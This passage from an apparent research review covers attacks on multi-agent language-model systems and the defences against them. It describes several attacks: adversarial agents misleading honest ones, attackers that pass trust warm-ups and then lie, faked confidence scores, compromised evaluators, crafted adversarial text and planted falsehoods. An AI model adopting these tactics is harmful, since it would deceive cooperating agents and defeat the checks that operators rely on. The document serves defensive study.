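When B, C and any further honest agents each give A a share w of their trust, the formula for three agents becomes

x = λw/(1 − λ(1 − w)),

and they switch when λ exceeds 1/(1 + w). If every agent trusts all the others equally, w shrinks as the group grows. If A always holds half of everyone's attention, it doesn't. The table shows where the honest agents settle at λ = 0.8.

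| Agents, including A | Final opinion if trust is equal | Final opinion if A keeps half of the trust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

With equal trust, a group of six or more would resist A. When Abedini and colleagues increased the number of agents from four to eight, the attacker generally misled a smaller share of the honest agents. The researchers call adding agents a "simple and yet powerful robustness mechanism". As the theory predicts, it helped less when the attacker was at the hub, because there the honest agents hear only from the attacker.

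Kraidia and colleagues, writing in *Scientific Reports*, were less hopeful about adding agents or rounds. In their debates, one persuasive adversary lowered accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Their results closely match an earlier experiment. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also found that adding agents or rounds did not stop the adversary from doing damage.

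In the main tests by Amayuelas and colleagues, two honest agents and one adversary debated for three rounds and then voted. On general-knowledge questions, the group's accuracy fell by 30 percentage points between the first round and the last with GPT-3.5, but by only 6 with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o agents agreed with the adversary less as the debate went on, while agents built on four weaker models agreed with it more.

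The two lines of work are compatible on the number of rounds. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, opinions approach their final values and stay there, so extra rounds only give the attacker's influence time to take full effect. Longer debates don't help honest groups much either. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that accuracy levelled off or fluctuated as rounds were added. Increasing the number of agents from two to six raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 53.4% to 56.6%, although it dipped in between.

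The results on group size are compatible if the adversary keeps its share of the attention as the group grows. That is plausible, because its message reaches everyone and may be the only dissenting one. The adversary also seems to get more attention when its arguments are better. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4o's group gained 2.6 points during a debate with an ordinary adversary. It lost 5 points when Amayuelas and colleagues let the adversary draft several arguments and send the one that a ranking model scored highest. Kraidia and colleagues found that this technique strengthened the attack, as did letting the adversary look up material, even when the material was poor.

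The other experiments do contradict the word "powerful". Groups of eight had fewer misled agents, which is a real improvement, but the insider trained by Ju and colleagues did about as much damage to groups of that size as to smaller ones. Extra agents should help against an attacker that merely repeats itself, but much less against one that argues well.

### Lowering trust in suspects

The remaining remedy is to reduce w for agents that look unreliable. In Abedini and colleagues' method, the system's owner inserts questions with known answers and scores each agent on the answer it gives before seeing the other agents' answers. The owner then attaches the scores to the agents' messages and instructs every agent to follow the highest-scoring agents instead of the majority.

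They tried three versions. In the warm-up version, agents answer ten questions before the real work, and each agent's trust score is the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives a score of 0.64. The scores then stay fixed. In the sparse version, every agent starts with a score of 0.5, and the owner updates the scores on a random 20% of the real questions. The combined version starts with a warm-up and continues with sparse updates. The table shows the percentage of honest agents misled. The adaptive attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and starts lying afterwards.

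| Attacker | Defence | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Ordinary | Sparse | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Ordinary | Warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Adaptive | Warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Adaptive | Combined | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

The defence worked well against the ordinary attacker in every case except MiniMax with sparse updates. Against the adaptive attacker, frozen scores were far worse than no defence, because the honest agents had instructions to follow whoever scored highest. The combined version recovered most of this loss, but GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS and MiniMax still did worse with it against the adaptive attacker than with no defence against the ordinary one.

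The same thing happens in the payroll vote. Suppose B and C each get eight of ten warm-up questions right, for a score of 0.64. If A gets two right, it scores 0.04 and receives 0.04/0.68, or about 6%, of B's trust. A then wins only if λ is above 0.94. If A gets all ten right, it scores 1 and receives 61% of B's trust. The threshold for λ then drops to 0.62, below the 0.67 that applied when B trusted everyone equally.

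Sparse updates correct this slowly. Under the published settings, an agent that starts with a score of 1 and gets every checked answer wrong still has a score of 0.61 after three checks. When one question in five is checked, three checks take about 15 questions on average.

Abedini and colleagues say that the trust scores preserve cooperation, but their results for the defence measure only how often the attacker succeeds. An honest agent that does badly on the test questions will lose influence even on subjects it knows well. The owner also needs questions with known answers, which are hard to write when the agents are judging which worker suits a job. Agents from different companies may have no common owner to test them. *SentinelNet* (2025) proposes sentinel nodes that judge agents relative to one another, using a scoring method learned from simulated attacks on debates.

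An attacker that wants the payroll records needs to win only one vote. It can answer every test question truthfully, argue honestly about every other job, and defend Y only in that vote. Abedini and colleagues mention attackers that target only specific decisions but leave them to future work.

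## Byzantine fault tolerance applied to language-model agents

Trust scores work only if they identify the unreliable agents. Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols don't require this, only a limit on how many agents may be compromised. But they assume that every honest agent follows the protocol exactly, as an ordinary program would. That assumption can fail even without an attacker when a language model decides what to send and when to stop.

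### Agreement without an attacker

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* with a game much like Ju and colleagues' number game. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and in each round it sees the others' numbers and the reasons they give. The game ends when at least two-thirds of the agents vote to stop. The group succeeds if all the honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it. If 50 rounds pass without enough votes to stop, the group fails.

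No agent prefers one number to another, so ordinary programs could easily agree by exchanging numbers once and adopting the smallest. The language models succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs without attackers.

| Runs without attackers | Successful |
|---|---|
| All | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions mention possible attackers | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions don't mention attackers | 75.4% |
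| Groups of four, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of sixteen, both models | 33.3% |

Merely mentioning attackers lowered the larger model's result by 16 points and roughly doubled the time it took to agree. A company that warns its agents about sabotage may therefore get more deadlocks even if nobody attacks.

Berdoz and colleagues added one to four attackers to eight honest agents running on Qwen3-14B. A single attacker made the success rate collapse. The groups ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad number. The attackers couldn't equivocate, suppress messages or pose as other agents, but they could vote to continue. With one attacker, six of the nine agents must vote to stop, so the group can still finish if two honest agents don't. With four attackers, eight of the twelve must vote to stop, so all the honest agents have to.

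Both models are small and come from one family, and the attackers used only one strategy, so stronger models may do much better.

### Trimming extreme values

A company doesn't have to leave the whole protocol to the model. An ordinary program can choose which messages the model sees, or combine the numbers itself. LeBlanc and colleagues published a method of the second kind, W-MSR, in 2013, for agents that try to agree on a number despite up to f compromised neighbours each. In every round, each agent does the following:

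1. Of the numbers above its own, it discards the f highest, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
2. Of the numbers below its own, it discards the f lowest in the same way.
3. It averages the remaining numbers with its own.

Suppose B starts at 0, C starts at 1, and a compromised A always reports 5. If B and C averaged all three numbers in each round, both would move to 2, then to 3, and approach 5.

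With W-MSR and f = 1, B receives 1 and 5, discards the 5 and moves to 0.5. C receives 0 and 5, discards both and stays at 1. On later steps B moves to 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1, which is within the honest agents' starting range.

In a group of three, A can still prevent agreement by equivocating. If it reports −5 to B and 5 to C, B discards the −5 and C's 1, while C discards the 5 and B's 0, so neither ever changes its value. A fourth agent, D, that started at 1 like C would end this deadlock. B would receive −5, 1 and 1, discard the −5 and one of the 1s, and average the remaining 1 with its own 0 to get 0.5.

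Whether trimming works therefore depends on who can hear whom. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) states the condition for filters of this type. If any f or fewer agents are removed, then for any two non-overlapping groups among the rest, at least one group must contain an agent that hears from at least f + 1 of the remaining agents outside its group. Three agents fail this test for f = 1, because once A is removed, B and C each hear from only one other agent. If every agent can hear every other, the condition reduces to the familiar n ≥ 3f + 1.

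Anand and Pappas tried a similar filter on 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. The agents had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, while some attackers pushed the group towards the low end and others towards the high end. A program removed the highest and lowest proposals before the honest agents saw them.

With the filter set to remove six numbers from each end, all ten runs succeeded whether there were zero, two or four attackers. Without the filter, six of ten runs succeeded with no attackers, three with two attackers and two with four. The company therefore doesn't need to know the exact number of attackers, provided it doesn't guess too low. But success meant only that the honest agents ended on the same number, even if none of them had started with it.

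With 15 honest agents, the classical bound allows for seven attackers, but the filter kept working with more. Anand and Pappas explain that some attack will succeed beyond the bound, but that these attackers didn't use one that would. They hadn't been told about the filter and proposed extreme values, which it is designed to remove. An attacker that proposed numbers within the honest range could get past the filter.

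A vote between workers X and Y has no extreme values to trim. Trimming requires a number for each answer, such as an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Designs for language-model agents differ mainly in whether that number comes from the agent that gave the answer, a panel of evaluators, or each agent that receives the answer.

### Asking each agent how confident it is

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, weight answers by the confidence of the agents that gave them. Their method, CP-WBFT, works as follows:

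1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's confidence is higher than its own.
3. For each answer, the group averages the confidence of the agents that now support it. The answer with the highest average wins, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie.

The score can come from asking the model how sure it is, or from a small classifier that estimates it from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it produces the answer. Zheng and colleagues trained such classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. The best classifiers' predictions were correct for about 85% of answers to school mathematics problems and 93–95% of answers on a safety test. Using a classifier requires access to the model's activations, which commercial providers usually don't give.

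The test groups had seven agents, six of them "Byzantine". The safety test, XSTest, checks whether a model can tell harmless questions from harmful ones that sound similar. The table shows the results when every agent could receive messages from every other agent.

| Source of the confidence score | Task | Agents right at first | Agents right at the end | Group's answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
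| The model's own statement | Mathematics | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| The model's own statement | Safety | 26% | 30% | 30% |
| Internal activations | Mathematics | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Internal activations | Safety | 14% | 100% | 100% |

In groups of fifteen agents, fourteen of them Byzantine, the version based on activations again got every answer right. The version based on stated confidence got 80% of the mathematics problems and 40% of the safety questions right.

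### Six malicious agents out of seven

These results seem to break the classical limit of fewer than one third faulty agents, but the "malicious" agents ran on a weaker model and weren't trying to do harm. One version paired GPT-3.5 Turbo with an honest GPT-4o mini, and the other paired Llama 3 with an honest Llama 3.1. For each task, Zheng and colleagues picked ten questions that the stronger model answered well and the weaker one answered badly.

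In the mathematics test with stated confidence, 70% of the agents' first answers were right. Even if the honest agent never made a mistake, the six malicious ones must have been right at least about 65% of the time. In the tests with activations, one agent in seven was right at first, presumably always the stronger model, and the classifier picked it out. This is useful evidence that the method can recognise mistakes, but it doesn't show that the method can recognise lies. Each test had only ten questions, so a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in four.

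The classical limit determines when all the honest agents can be sure of reaching the same decision, whatever the attackers do. If only one agent is honest, this agreement is automatic because there is no other honest agent to disagree with. The experiment instead measured accuracy on questions that an agent can answer alone. An agent that ignored the others and solved the problem correctly would tolerate any number of attackers, but it could not do this if it had to find out how another agent had voted.

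Under the scoring rule, one agent can prevail over six because an answer with one supporter at 0.95 beats an answer with six supporters at 0.90. This lets a lone honest agent overrule six attackers, but it also lets a lone attacker overrule six honest agents. The messages may be identical in both cases, so no counting rule can tolerate six attackers out of seven in general.

### Faked confidence

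An attacker can exploit this rule by claiming high confidence, without offering any argument. Suppose B backs X with a confidence of 0.8, C backs X with 0.7, and the attacker, A, backs Y and claims 1.0. In the second step, B and C both switch to Y because A reported the highest confidence, and the vote for Y is unanimous.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) make and test this objection in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. They gave one attacker in each group of seven a false confidence of 1.0. On 30 commonsense questions, the accuracy of the four honest agents running on GPT-5 fell from 85% to 17% after they used CP-WBFT.

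One reply is to measure A's confidence from its activations instead of letting A report a number. This helps if the company runs A's model itself and the attacker can't tamper with the measurement. If A belongs to another organisation, B would still be relying on whatever A's operator reported. Even on the company's own machines, an attacker who had retrained the model might have changed how it represents false answers. Zheng and colleagues didn't test the classifier against such a model.

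The other reply is to stop asking the agent that gave the answer.

### A panel of evaluators and a median

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a leaderless system in which some agents answer and others judge the answers. In many other protocols, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. If several leaders in a row are compromised, the group has to start again each time. A mediocre answer can also win, because voters accept a proposal that is better than their own, even when another agent has a much better one.

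DecentLLMs avoids both problems by comparing all the answers at once:

1. Several workers answer the question without seeing one another's answers.
2. They send their answers to the evaluators through a broadcast protocol that stops a worker from giving different evaluators different answers.
3. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, including factual errors, invented facts and faulty logic.
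4. The evaluators exchange their scores through the same kind of protocol, so all the honest ones hold the same set.
5. Each evaluator combines the scores for every answer with a geometric median and selects the answer with the highest result.

Taking the median of the evaluators' scores limits how far one false score can move the result. Suppose two honest evaluators give worker X's application 8 and 8.5 out of 10, and a compromised one gives it 1. The mean is 5.8, but the median, the middle of the three scores, is 8. Lowering the false score to 0 would reduce the mean further but leave the median at 8. If the attacker gave X a 10 instead, the median would be 8.5. The attacker can therefore only move the median within the range of the two honest scores.

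That may still be enough if the honest evaluators disagree about Y. Suppose they give it 4 and 9, and the attacker gives it 10. Y's median is 9, which beats X's 8, although the honest evaluators gave Y an average of only 6.5.

With five criteria, each evaluator's scores form a point in five-dimensional space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all of these points. A distant point pulls on the geometric median no harder than a near one, but it pulls harder on the mean. With a single criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

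The design assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that most workers and most evaluators are honest. The formal version is slightly stricter and allows one compromised evaluator only if the panel has at least five members.

### Testing the median

Jo and Park used small open-weight models as workers and larger ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, as evaluators. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, DecentLLMs answered 71 correctly, compared with 64 for voting that required a two-thirds quorum and 50 for majority voting. But for this comparison, they assumed that the leader in the rival systems would propose an answer ranked about a third or half of the way down the list and that the others would accept it, rather than running those systems. The comparison therefore shows that a top-ranked answer is better than a middling one, but gives little evidence of how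 often leaders propose middling ones. They also didn't check whether the stronger evaluators would have scored higher by answering the questions themselves.

In simulations, the evaluators took about 221 seconds to decide, regardless of the number of attackers. Leader-based systems took longer with each compromised leader, under the pessimistic assumption that all compromised leaders served before any honest ones.

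To test the geometric median, Jo and Park took one question and added compromised evaluators to a panel of eight honest ones. The compromised evaluators gave a malicious worker's answer 100 points and every other answer zero. The geometric median selected an honest worker's answer until there were seven compromised evaluators. Jo and Park published the honest evaluators' scores, so readers can calculate which answer a plain mean would have selected.

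| Compromised evaluators | Mean score, best honest answer | Mean score, malicious answer | Winner by mean | Winner by geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9 | 31.2 | Honest | Honest |
| 5 | 54.6 | 52.4 | Honest | Honest |
| 6 | 50.7 | 55.8 | Malicious | Honest |
| 7 | 47.3 | 58.7 | Malicious | Malicious |

In this example, the geometric median withstood only one more attacker than the mean. The 100-point limit already restricts how far a false score can move the mean, and the honest evaluators had rated the malicious answer very low, partly because it contained an advertisement. A plausible wrong answer would be harder to reject. The honest evaluators gave high marks to one wrong answer, whose final score of 83.0 beat two correct answers with 80.4 and 55.6.

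The geometric median failed while eight of the fifteen evaluators were still honest. An ordinary median of their total scores would have given the best honest answer 66 points and the malicious one 39. The geometric median probably failed because the honest evaluators disagreed across the five criteria, so their pulls on the median partly cancelled out, while the seven false scores were identical and pulled in the same direction.

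### Letting each receiver judge

In the method of Lee and colleagues, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), every agent judges the answers it receives. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that any agent may have, including honest agents that are simply weak. The method has these steps:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer, without the score, to its neighbours.
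3. Each receiver solves the problem again, compares the result with every answer it has received, and scores those answers.
4. Among the answers that it scores below its own, it discards the lowest F, or all of them if there are fewer.
5. It reconsiders its answer in light of the rest, with instructions to keep its own if it still thinks that is correct.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 several times. A can no longer win by claiming to be certain, because B and C never use its claim. But with seven agents and the six rounds that Lee and colleagues used, this protection takes 91 language-model calls per question, compared with seven for a plain vote.

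SAC also requires the network of agents to be (F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of agents that don't overlap, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. This requirement ensures that the filter never removes all of an agent's neighbours. A network in which all seven agents can hear one another is 4-robust, which allows for F = 3, and some networks with fewer links are equally robust.

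Lee and colleagues also conclude that reliable agents stay connected to one another after filtering, but this isn't guaranteed if the attacker argues well. In the payroll vote, the network of three meets the condition for F = 1. Suppose the agents send reasons with their answers, and A is the attacker. B scores its own argument for X at 0.8, C's weaker argument for X at 0.7, and A's clever argument for Y at 0.9. B therefore discards C's answer and keeps A's. If C scores the arguments the same way, it discards B's answer, and the attacker's is the only outside answer that either B or C keeps.

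The experiments compared SAC with CP-WBFT in groups of seven agents. Each group had four strong honest agents, two weak honest agents and one attacker, except in the last row of the table, where the group had four strong honest agents and three attackers. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy when every agent could receive messages from all the others. The agents answered afresh for each method, so the starting accuracies sometimes differed, and in those cases the "before" column gives both.

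| Strong agents' model | Task | Before | After CP-WBFT | After SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 school competition problems | 81% | 50% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 30 commonsense questions | 85% / 83% | 17% | 82% |
| Qwen3-4B | 500 school competition problems | 68% | 47% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2025, a harder competition | 78% / 74% | 0% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | HMMT-25, a student competition | 100% | 10% | 93% |

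SAC prevented most of the damage, but in four of the five tests the strong agents ended slightly worse than they began. The weak agents usually improved. In the last test, all four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had the right answer to every problem before they communicated. They were a majority of the seven agents, so a vote without discussion would have been right every time. After six rounds of SAC, the majority was right 93.3% of the time.

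The attacker in these tests sent an answer that a weak model had given to a different question, along with its false confidence score. This attack is hard to resist for CP-WBFT, which trusts the score, but easy for an agent that solves the problem itself and compares the results. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of attack, and that an overconfident agent may discard good answers and stay wrong. SAC recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to Ju and colleagues' trained insider, which argued for its answers.

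When the receiver does the judging, an attacker would therefore target the argument instead of the confidence score. A company could make the receiver harder to fool by giving it a tool to check X's record, which these experiments didn't include.

### Other ways to make a model malicious

*Among Us* (2026) covers a wider range of malicious models. It creates them by instructing a model, steering its internal activations, training it on examples, or using reinforcement learning to reward the desired behaviour. It then tests them on ten datasets in systems where several models work together. The malicious models lowered performance, and the proposed defences recovered most of the loss.

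The researchers tested the defences mainly in systems where models exchange text or where a program calls separate models through their interfaces. It remains open whether the defences also work when models combine their word probabilities or parameters, and the researchers caution that more adaptive attackers might behave differently. A company also can't judge from an average over ten datasets how the defences would fare against an attacker that targets a single vote.

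### Whether unpredictable agents need new verification methods

A language model may answer the same question differently each time. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that classical protocols therefore do not apply to such agents, because these protocols assume deterministic, verifiable behaviour. Chu credits Jo and Park with a proof that agents whose behaviour is partly random require new verification methods.

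The paper in which Jo and Park introduce DecentLLMs contains no theorem about stochastic agents. The system relies on signatures, reliable broadcast and the geometric median, which are all established tools. Jo and Park say that the evaluators' scoring needs to become more reliable. They also say that it is difficult to get consistent outputs from language models, but they describe this as a challenge for a future application that would feed the models' answers to programs on a blockchain.

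The broader claim is also too strong. Classical protocols require honest agents to follow the rules for exchanging and counting messages, but an ordinary program can do that, leaving the language model only to choose the vote. The protocol works the same way whether an agent chooses its vote by careful reasoning or at random, as long as it sends the same vote to everyone. The experiments by Anand and Pappas are consistent with this, since an old filter helped unpredictable models agree, at least against simple attackers.

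Randomness is a problem when agents must produce identical results. A PBFT client waits for f + 1 matching replies, but two honest language models may never word a report the same way. A person or program then has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, and if a language model decides, an attacker can try to mislead it too. The payroll vote avoids this problem because the only possible answers are X and Y.

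Chu raises a separate problem that is harder to solve through engineering. Classical protocols assume a fixed limit on the number of compromised agents, but a compromised language model may be able to pass malicious instructions to its peers in ordinary messages. A group of four that starts with one compromised agent is within the limit. If that agent takes over a second one during the discussion, the group exceeds the limit and the protocol cannot detect the change.

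## False evidence shared by every voter, and checks on what a vote rests on

Suppose A, B and C are all honest this time, but an attacker has falsified Y's record in the personnel database that all three consult. Each agent reads the record, judges it sensibly and votes for Y. Nobody has equivocated, missed the deadline or forged a signature.

### A ceiling that extra voters can't raise

Let s be the probability that the shared record is false, and assume that a false record misleads every agent. The group can then be right only when the record is true, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − s, however many agents vote. If s = 0.1, for example, the group is right at most 90% of the time.

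If the record is true with probability 0.9, and each agent independently picks the right worker with probability 0.8 when it is, a majority of three agents is right with probability 0.9 × 0.896, or about 0.81. With a hundred agents and 51 votes needed, the vote would go wrong on a true record less than once in ten billion times, so accuracy is practically 0.9. Adding the other 97 agents removes the errors caused by individual misjudgement but not those caused by a false record.

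A shared source also makes unanimity less informative. With three independent agents and a reliable record, a unanimous vote is right 98.5% of the time and a two-to-one vote 80% of the time. With s = 0.1, a unanimous vote is right only 81% of the time, hardly better than a two-to-one vote. In the group of a hundred, a unanimous vote ought to raise suspicion, because agents that each err a fifth of the time would almost never all agree unless something had misled them all.

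The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own source. How much this helps depends on what goes wrong, as the group's probability of being right shows:

| Situation | One shared source | Three separate sources |
|---|---|---|
| Each source false by accident 10% of the time, agents otherwise never err | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Each source false by accident 10% of the time, agents otherwise right 80% of the time | 0.81 | 0.81 |
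| Attacker falsifies one source, agents otherwise right 80% of the time | 0 | 0.64 |

Giving each voter a separate source barely helps against accidental errors when the agents make many mistakes of their own. It helps a great deal against an attacker, because falsifying one of three sources then achieves only as much as compromising one of three voters. The attacker also chooses which record to falsify, so a database that is 99% accurate overall may still supply false evidence for the vote the attacker wants to change.

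### Counting sources as well as voters

Sources that look separate may share an origin. B might consult the company's HR portal and C its staff directory, but if both copy from one database, a single false entry reaches both agents. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes tracing each voter's evidence back to its origins and counting the smallest number of separate faults that could reach enough voters to approve an action. The paper calls this number the structural epistemic cut. For a vote needing two approvals, the cut is one if the portal and the directory share a database, and two if no fault can reach more than one voter.

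If an action needs m approvals and no single fault reaches more than r voters, the cut (the fewest faults that together reach m voters) is at least m/r, rounded up, and at most m. Adding voters without raising m can't increase the cut, because any faults that reached m voters before still do. Discovering that voters share a source can lower the cut but can't raise it. To raise a cut of one, a company therefore has to separate the agents' sources or require more approvals.

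He and Yu tested the idea by simulating three reviewers who decided whether to approve an unsafe action while one source was false. The table shows how often the group approved the action.

| Reviewers | Two approvals needed | Three approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
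| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

He and Yu used simulated reviewers instead of language models and programmed each one to fail with a set probability when a fault reached it, so the simulation couldn't show whether a different real model would have noticed the false evidence. They also left faults in the models themselves out of this comparison, which favours the third row. The simulation does confirm that adding voters makes approval of an unsafe action slightly more likely when most of them are likely to be misled. A single reviewer approved the unsafe action 96% of the time, and a majority of seven with the same evidence approved it every time.

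Reviewers with separate sources also disagreed more often. When two approvals were needed, they disagreed in about 91% of cases, compared with 26% when they shared a source. A company can treat that disagreement as a warning, provided it doesn't discard the minority vote once two other reviewers have agreed.

He and Yu have also written 120 tasks for testing real models, but they leave running them to later work. In one task, an agent proposes to delete a database copy that still has three active queries. One of three evidence packages falsely reports that there are none, but each of the other two contains enough information to reject the proposal.

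### An attacker who knows one agent

An attacker who can't edit the database may still be able to submit a document that every agent reads, such as Y's application for the job. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, studied whether such an attacker can mislead a group using a full copy of one agent's model, without knowing which models the others use. The attacker might have A's model, for example, because its developer published it. The attacker controls no votes, and A is an influenced agent rather than a compromised one.

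The simplest method is to use the copy to search for text that makes A give the wrong answer, and add that text to the document. In a group this often fails, because the other agents persuade A to change its answer. M-Spoiler, a method from Liu and colleagues, therefore simulates the discussion too. The copy of A debates a second copy, which is told to disagree stubbornly whenever the first copy gives the attacker's answer. The search favours text that keeps the first copy on that answer over several turns.

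In the main test, two agents discussed whether a request was harmful or safe, and the attack succeeded only if both settled on the attacker's verdict. The known agent always ran on Qwen2-7B. Without an attack, the pairs reached that verdict in at most 2.5% of cases.

| Other agent's model | Text crafted against the known agent alone | Text crafted with a simulated debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 95.8% | 98.6% |
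| Llama 3 | 72.9% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 | 25.7% | 57.6% |
| Mistral | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Guanaco | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Vicuna | 6.6% | 7.6% |

The attack worked almost as well when the second agent ran on Llama 3, which comes from another company, as when both agents ran on the known model. It hardly worked when the second agent ran on Vicuna. Using a different model for the second agent can therefore prevent nearly all of these attacks or almost none, and a company would have to test the particular pair to find out.

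With Mistral, only a fifth of the discussions ended with both agents on the attacker's verdict, but half ended without the pair giving the right answer. In a payroll vote that required both agents to agree, discussions where the pair settled on neither the right answer nor the attacker's verdict could still leave the job unassigned.

All of these are small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, and searching for the text requires access to the known model's internal calculations. An attacker facing a group of commercial models would lack that access and would have to rely on text crafted against an open model also working on a closed one.

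### One falsehood passed from agent to agent

Agents that divide up a job build on one another's results, so a false statement can mislead agents that never see where it came from. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (*From Spark to Fire*, 2026) measured how far one plausible but outdated statement spread in groups built with six popular software frameworks. They put the statement in the first agent's standing instructions and counted an agent as affected if its output repeated or relied on it.

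In five of the six frameworks, every agent was eventually affected, even in some groups where one agent was assigned to review the others' work. In groups where every agent hears all the others, all of them were affected within about three messages. In chains, the statement spread one agent at a time.

The starting point mattered a great deal in groups organised around a central agent, as it did in the persuasion experiments. The table shows the share of agents affected.

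| Framework | Falsehood starts at the central agent | Falsehood starts at an outer agent |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from epidemics. In each round, every affected neighbour has a probability β of passing the falsehood on to an agent, and an affected agent drops it with probability δ. If pᵢ is the probability that agent i is affected, its probability after the next round is

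(1 − δ)pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − the product of (1 − βpⱼ) over all the neighbours j it hears from).

The first term covers agents that keep the falsehood, and the second covers those that newly adopt it. For groups where every agent can hear every other, the best fit had β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. If A in the payroll group keeps repeating a false claim, B and C each have a 37% chance of believing it after one round under these values, 65% after two and 82% after three. If they heard it only from A, the chance would be about 59% after two rounds and 73% after three.

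At the start, a falsehood tends to grow if β times a measure of how densely the agents are connected exceeds δ. When all n agents hear one another, that measure is n − 1, so a falsehood spreads more easily in larger groups. Agents here have no initial opinion pulling them back, unlike those in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Xie and colleagues present the growth condition as a rough guide, not a calibrated forecast.

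Because an outside attacker couldn't normally edit an agent's standing instructions, the researchers also planted falsehoods through ordinary messages. A plainly stated falsehood reached the group's final product in fewer than 12% of tasks in almost every setting, though one group accepted it in 47%. When the researchers made the message look credible, the rate rose to between 77% and 100% in five frameworks and between 32% and 52% in CrewAI. Having a central agent doesn't alone explain CrewAI's lower rate, because LangGraph has one too.

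### Checking claims before they spread

The defence that Xie and colleagues propose leaves the group's layout alone and checks every message on its way:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims.
2. A program compares each claim with a record of claims already confirmed. It lets through those that follow from the record and sends back those that contradict it, with the conflicting evidence.
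3. For a claim that does neither, it either attaches a warning or looks for evidence, depending on the setting. The fast setting only attaches warnings, the balanced one checks unknown claims from influential agents, and the strict one checks all of them.
4. If an agent keeps resubmitting a contradicted claim, the program removes the claim and lets the rest of the message through.

Xie and colleagues compared this with asking agents to review their own messages and with two existing guards. AGrail checks whole messages, and CFG checks the routes between agents. The table shows results averaged over three frameworks. A finished task counts as usable only if it does not contain the falsehood.

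| Defence | Free of the falsehood | Usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review themselves | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| New defence, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| New defence, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| New defence, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| CFG | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

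The two older guards kept most results clean largely by stopping the work, so the second column alone makes them look much better than they are. Letting the program identify false claims but not block them also helped little, with 3.1% of results clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

The strict setting uses nearly three times as many tokens as the fast one and produces about five more usable results per hundred. More importantly for a payroll vote, its checks rely on a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves. If an attacker has falsified the database the checker consults, the checker will confirm the false claim and give the agents even more reason to believe it.

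### The Honest Quorum Problem

He and Yu (2026) give a general account of what these groups get wrong in *The Honest Quorum Problem*. They call a wrong judgement by an agent that follows the protocol an epistemic fault. The agent may approve a bad proposal, reject a good one, or abstain when the group needs its vote. A protocol has the Honest Quorum Problem if enough such agents can approve a bad proposal to give it a valid certificate, which is a set of matching signed approvals large enough for a quorum.

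Their main result is that no voting rule can exclude this possibility if it uses only the record of who signed which vote. Any set of votes that the rule accepts for worker Y could occur either when Y is the right worker or when the agents have all misjudged Y. The rule receives identical input in both cases, so it must accept Y in both. To guarantee a correct decision, the group needs something besides votes, such as a program that can test the answer, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a justified limit on how many honest agents can be wrong together.

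They also prove that adding copies of a model doesn't help against an error the copies share. If some event makes every copy approve the same bad proposal, and the copies alone can fill the quorum, the probability of a wrong decision is at least the probability of that event, however many copies there are. For a false record that misleads everyone, this minimum is s, the same limit as in the calculation above.

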